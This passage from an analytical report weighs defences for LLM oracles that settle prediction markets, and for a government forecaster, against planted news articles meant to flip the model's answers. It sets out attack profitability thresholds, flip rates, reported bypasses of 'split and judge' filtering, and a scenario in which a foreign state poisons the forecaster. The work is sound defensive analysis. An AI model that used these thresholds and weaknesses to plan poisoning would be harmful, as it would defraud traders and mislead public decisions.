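A $1,000 cap on a market's open interest would make a one-article attack unprofitable even if the planted article always changed the model's answer. Caps are therefore useful for a new, untested oracle. The cap should apply to the whole market because a limit on each account does little if one person can open several accounts. Limits on individuals make more sense on an exchange that verifies its customers' identities.

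Capping a market's size reduces the operator's fees. If the operator earns 1% of the final payout and the market would have grown to $100,000, the operator loses about $980 in fees by capping it at $2,100, or about $860 by capping it at $14,300. Verifying answers costs far less, so a low cap is mainly for contracts that the operator can't verify well. A platform that relies on voters' stakes could also cap large markets instead of rejecting them. Under the stake rule of Liu and colleagues, $200,000 of committed stake and a 65% voting threshold would support a market of up to $130,000.

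Caps also help when the attacker can change the event itself. A better oracle would not help in that case, because if someone were paid to say a word, it would correctly report that they said it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives, has warned platforms about bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. According to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*, platforms must address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing such contracts.

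An operator might also stop trading before the outcome is clear, so that nobody can buy losing tokens for $0.03. A newcomer who had to pay $0.30 would lose money at an s of 0.1, whatever the payout. But early closing doesn't deter traders who already hold losing tokens. Because they can no longer sell those tokens, the only new cost of an attack is the article. At an s of 0.1, planting an article would be profitable for anyone with more than $10,000 at stake.

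### Comparing the options for one contract

The rain contract is unusually cheap to defend because a program can read the weather record directly, so an attacker has to tamper with the record itself. If tampering costs $20,000 and always works, the largest safe payout is about $20,600. But a program can read nine rain gauges almost as cheaply as one. If the contract's rules accept the majority reading, the attacker has to corrupt five gauges, and the limit rises to about $103,000. The higher limit requires that the gauges have separate owners and share no data feed that an attacker could alter instead.

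Suppose a contract with the same stakes depends on press reports, so the operator can't replace the model with a program. The next table compares five ways to protect it. The attacker would hold $100,000 in tokens if the operator allowed it. The "split and judge" rows use the defence that Zhang and Stadie tested, with eight parts and a model that screens each passage. A single invented article had a flip rate of 11% against this defence, and the table uses that rate as s.

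| Defence | Model calls | Cost per answer | Genuine evidence lost | Largest safe payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 1 | $980 in lost fees | None | $2,100 |
| Split and judge | 48 | $9 | 39% of passages | $12,500 |
| Split into 95 parts | 95 | $0.29 in model fees | Stories with few reports carry little weight | $102,000 |
| Verify 73%, with $20,000 penalty | 1 | $47 | None | $100,000 |
| Split and judge, verify 25%, with $20,000 penalty | 48 | $25 | 39% of passages | $100,000 |

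These costs include delay. If checking takes a day, traders lose about $14 in interest on $100,000 at 5% a year. Verifying 73% of answers costs $37 for the checks and $10 for the delay. For the split and judge, most of the $9 pays people to handle the extra answers the system withholds.

Splitting into 95 parts looks cheapest, but few events have enough independent coverage to fill them, and nobody has tested a system with so many. The size of the payout each defence can protect also depends on the price of an article. At $10 an article, 95 parts would protect payouts only up to about $1,000, and the split and judge up to $125.

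Combining the split and judge with verification saves $22 per answer over verification alone, but some of that saving may disappear if the attacker adapts. Zhang and Stadie's 16 altered copies raised the flip rate to 18%. At that flip rate and $10 a copy, the operator would have to verify 43% of answers, and the total cost would be about $37.

A small loss of accuracy could cost far more than the $22 saving. If a false settlement costs the defender $100,000, one extra false settlement in about 4,500 answers would cancel the saving. Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy under either defence, tested separately, but their test could easily have missed a loss of several percentage points. To be 95% confident that a defence causes fewer than one extra false settlement in 4,500 answers, an operator would need to test about 13,500 contracts and find none.

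For a large contract, verification is therefore the safer choice, provided that attackers would really face the penalty. If they are anonymous and F is zero, verification alone isn't enough for this contract unless the check is more accurate. Adding the split and judge and verifying 71% of answers would deter the attacker without any penalty, at a total cost of about $54. For a $10,000 contract with the penalty, verification alone costs about $8 per answer and the split and judge about $7. That small saving is little reason to use the split and judge and risk discarding genuine news.

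### One article that serves many markets

A false report that a minister has resigned could settle contracts on the minister's departure, the next minister and the fall of the government. The attacker pays for the article only once, so the safe payout of $2,100 applies to all the linked contracts combined. If an operator caps ten such contracts at $2,100 each, an attacker who fills all ten can expect a profit of almost $8,900. To keep the total payout at $2,100, the operator would have to cap each of the ten at about $210.

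Linking the contracts also changes the verification rate. With ten contracts that pay out $10,000 each, an operator who treats them as separate would verify each one 16% of the time, at a total cost of about $82. If the operator corrects only the contracts it checks, and the attacker pays a single $20,000 penalty when one or more checks succeed, the attack still has an expected profit of about $23,000.

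Checking the ten linked questions as a group is safer and cheaper than checking them separately. One investigation into whether the minister has resigned can settle all ten. Carrying it out 73% of the time costs the operator $37 for the whole group and makes the attack unprofitable. The operator has to find the links between the questions before trading grows, which is difficult when another platform lists some of the contracts.

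### A spending rule that holds the threat fixed

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) proposed a widely used model for setting a security budget. In the model, a firm's expected loss is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance of an attempt and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Spending lowers the chance of success, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

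Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the initial expected loss. Suppose an attempt is certain, has a 50% chance of success and would cost the firm $400,000 if it succeeded, so the expected loss is $200,000. Under one of their curves, the best budget is about $41,400, or 21% of that loss. It reduces the expected loss to about $141,400, and each further dollar spent would save less than a dollar.

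The model assumes that defences don't change how often a threat arises. That suits an oracle's ordinary mistakes, since the number of awkwardly worded questions doesn't depend on how well the operator handles them. It is a poor fit for planted information, because an attacker looks at the defences before deciding whether to try. In the rain example, an operator who hadn't committed to a verification rate faced an attack on about one answer in 900, for an expected loss of $56 per answer. The 37% limit would allow spending of about $20, but a commitment that costs $37 would save the whole $56 because attackers would stop trying.

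Gordon and Loeb also leave out cases where one investment protects several assets with related risks, such as a single check that protects linked contracts. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends their model to attacks that arrive in clusters, which might happen if one successful attack on an oracle led others to copy it.

In Ebel and Mitra's (2022) model, from *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, the defender spends first and the attacker then decides how many attempts to make. The attacker makes no attempts once the chance that each one succeeds falls below roughly the attempt's cost divided by the reward. This threshold is almost the same as the break-even condition for a planted article, s = c/G. They call the defender's spending needed to reach it the "Price of Deterrence".

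Spending less than this can provoke more attempts. In one case that they plot, an attempt costs the attacker 1, a breach is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, and each attempt on the undefended system has a 75% chance of success. Their formulas give these results:

| Defender's spending | Attempts | Defender's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| 1.7 (best budget in Gordon and Loeb's model) | 3.6 | 8.6 |
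| 6.9 (price of deterrence) | 0 | 6.9 |

The attacker tries harder against the partly defended system because each attempt is less likely to work but the reward is still worth pursuing. Complete deterrence is the cheapest option here, although it costs 92% of the expected cost of a breach by a single attempt. With other values, the best choice may be to spend nothing or an amount in between, and a small change in the system's initial weakness can change which choice is best. Ebel and Mitra also assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, which isn't true of several articles about the same invented event. An operator can't copy their figures but should calculate the cost of full deterrence before settling for a modest improvement.

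### A procedure for choosing

1. Group the contracts that one falsehood could settle, estimate the largest payout for each group, and cap those that are hard to verify.
2. Attack a private copy of the oracle to measure s, and give verifiers some deliberately false answers to measure d.
3. Calculate the attacker's expected profit. If it is positive, add the defence that removes the most profit per dollar, counting harm to clean answers as part of its cost.
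4. Tell the tester exactly how the new defence works, and let the tester change the attack.
5. Recalculate with the tester's best attack, and repeat from step 3 until that attack loses money. Then see whether any earlier defence has become unnecessary.

In the press-report example, the attacker starts with an expected profit of $46,000. The split and judge removes $39,000 of it for about $9, or roughly $4,300 of profit per dollar spent. Verification removes all of it for $47, or about $1,000 per dollar. If a test showed that the split and judge caused one extra false settlement in 1,000 answers, its cost would rise to about $109, and verification would be the better first choice. With only five or six defences to choose from, an operator can also evaluate every combination to avoid buying a cheap first step that turns out to be useless.

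Step 4 matters because defences tend to fail against the next version of an attack. Kim and colleagues point out that fixed filters for training data encourage attackers to write material that falls just below the detection threshold. Zhang and Stadie needed only one extra prompt to get around each of their two defences. The tester should have a budget close to a real attacker's, and the operator should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model or the search service.

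After UK banks introduced PINs, card fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in remote purchases rose sharply as attackers changed routes (Böhme and Moore, 2010). Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and doesn't know exactly which is cheapest. In each round, the attacker uses the cheapest route still open, if it is profitable. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who had to choose all defences at the start bought 12 and earned a 31% return on the spending. A defender who could add more later started with nine and earned 53%, even though attacks occurred in 6% of rounds rather than 2%.

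In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved that a defender who gradually moves money towards the routes attackers have used can eventually do almost as well as the best fixed defence. The defender doesn't need to know the attackers' motives in advance, but the proof assumes that the defender sees each attack, can move the budget freely and can survive several losses.

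An oracle may not meet these conditions. In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender with $1 million in assets loses $25,000 to each successful attack, but a false settlement can redistribute all the money in a market and may go unnoticed. An informed tester can find the cheapest remaining route of attack without those losses.

### Signs that the calculation is wrong

| Warning sign | Likely error |
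|---|---|
| Verifiers find attacks that should have lost money | G is too low, F is too high, or the attacker doesn't want money |
| Someone buys losing tokens in bulk after the outcome is clear | s may be above the token price |
| Verifiers miss more of the operator's deliberately false answers than expected | d is too high |
| The tester gets articles published for less than the assumed price | c is too high |
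| Another market or lender starts using the oracle's answers | G is too low |
| Removing one recent article changes many answers | s may be higher than in the test |
| The system withholds many more answers than usual | Harm to clean answers is too low, or someone is trying to overload the reviewers |

Any one of these is a reason to recalculate, but none proves that an attack is under way. People buy losing tokens for innocent reasons, such as reading the rules differently. Steady average accuracy is no evidence that the calculation is right. Zhang and Stadie recommend monitoring the evidence instead of the forecasts, for instance by tracing each decision to the passage that determined it.

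### When the attacker does not want money

Suppose a ministry uses an LLM forecaster to decide whether to build up a fuel reserve. A foreign government planning to cut off supplies wants the ministry to do nothing, so it plants reports that trade talks are going well. The ministry can't cap the payout from the attack, because there are no tokens to buy, and it can't fine or prosecute the foreign government.

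Suppose success is worth the equivalent of $50 million to the foreign government, which spends $1 million on the attack. With s at 0.5 and d at 0.9, the attack has an expected profit of $1.5 million even if the ministry verifies every forecast. Verification would have to catch at least 96% of attacks to eliminate that profit. But the ministry can't know how much the foreign government values success, and a government might attack even at an expected loss.

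The ministry should therefore focus on limiting its own loss. Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit does not apply here because they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. If a false forecast would cost $10 million and a check costs $5,000 and works 90% of the time, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a false forecast exceeds about one in 1,800. A threshold this low probably justifies checking every forecast of this kind. Officials could ask the negotiators directly whether the reported talks took place and compare the reports with shipping records.

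The ministry can also make a single false forecast less harmful. It might buy a quarter of the reserve immediately, whatever the model predicts, and ask for a new forecast before deciding whether to buy each remaining quarter. The foreign government would then have to keep up the deception for months while genuine reports about the talks accumulated.
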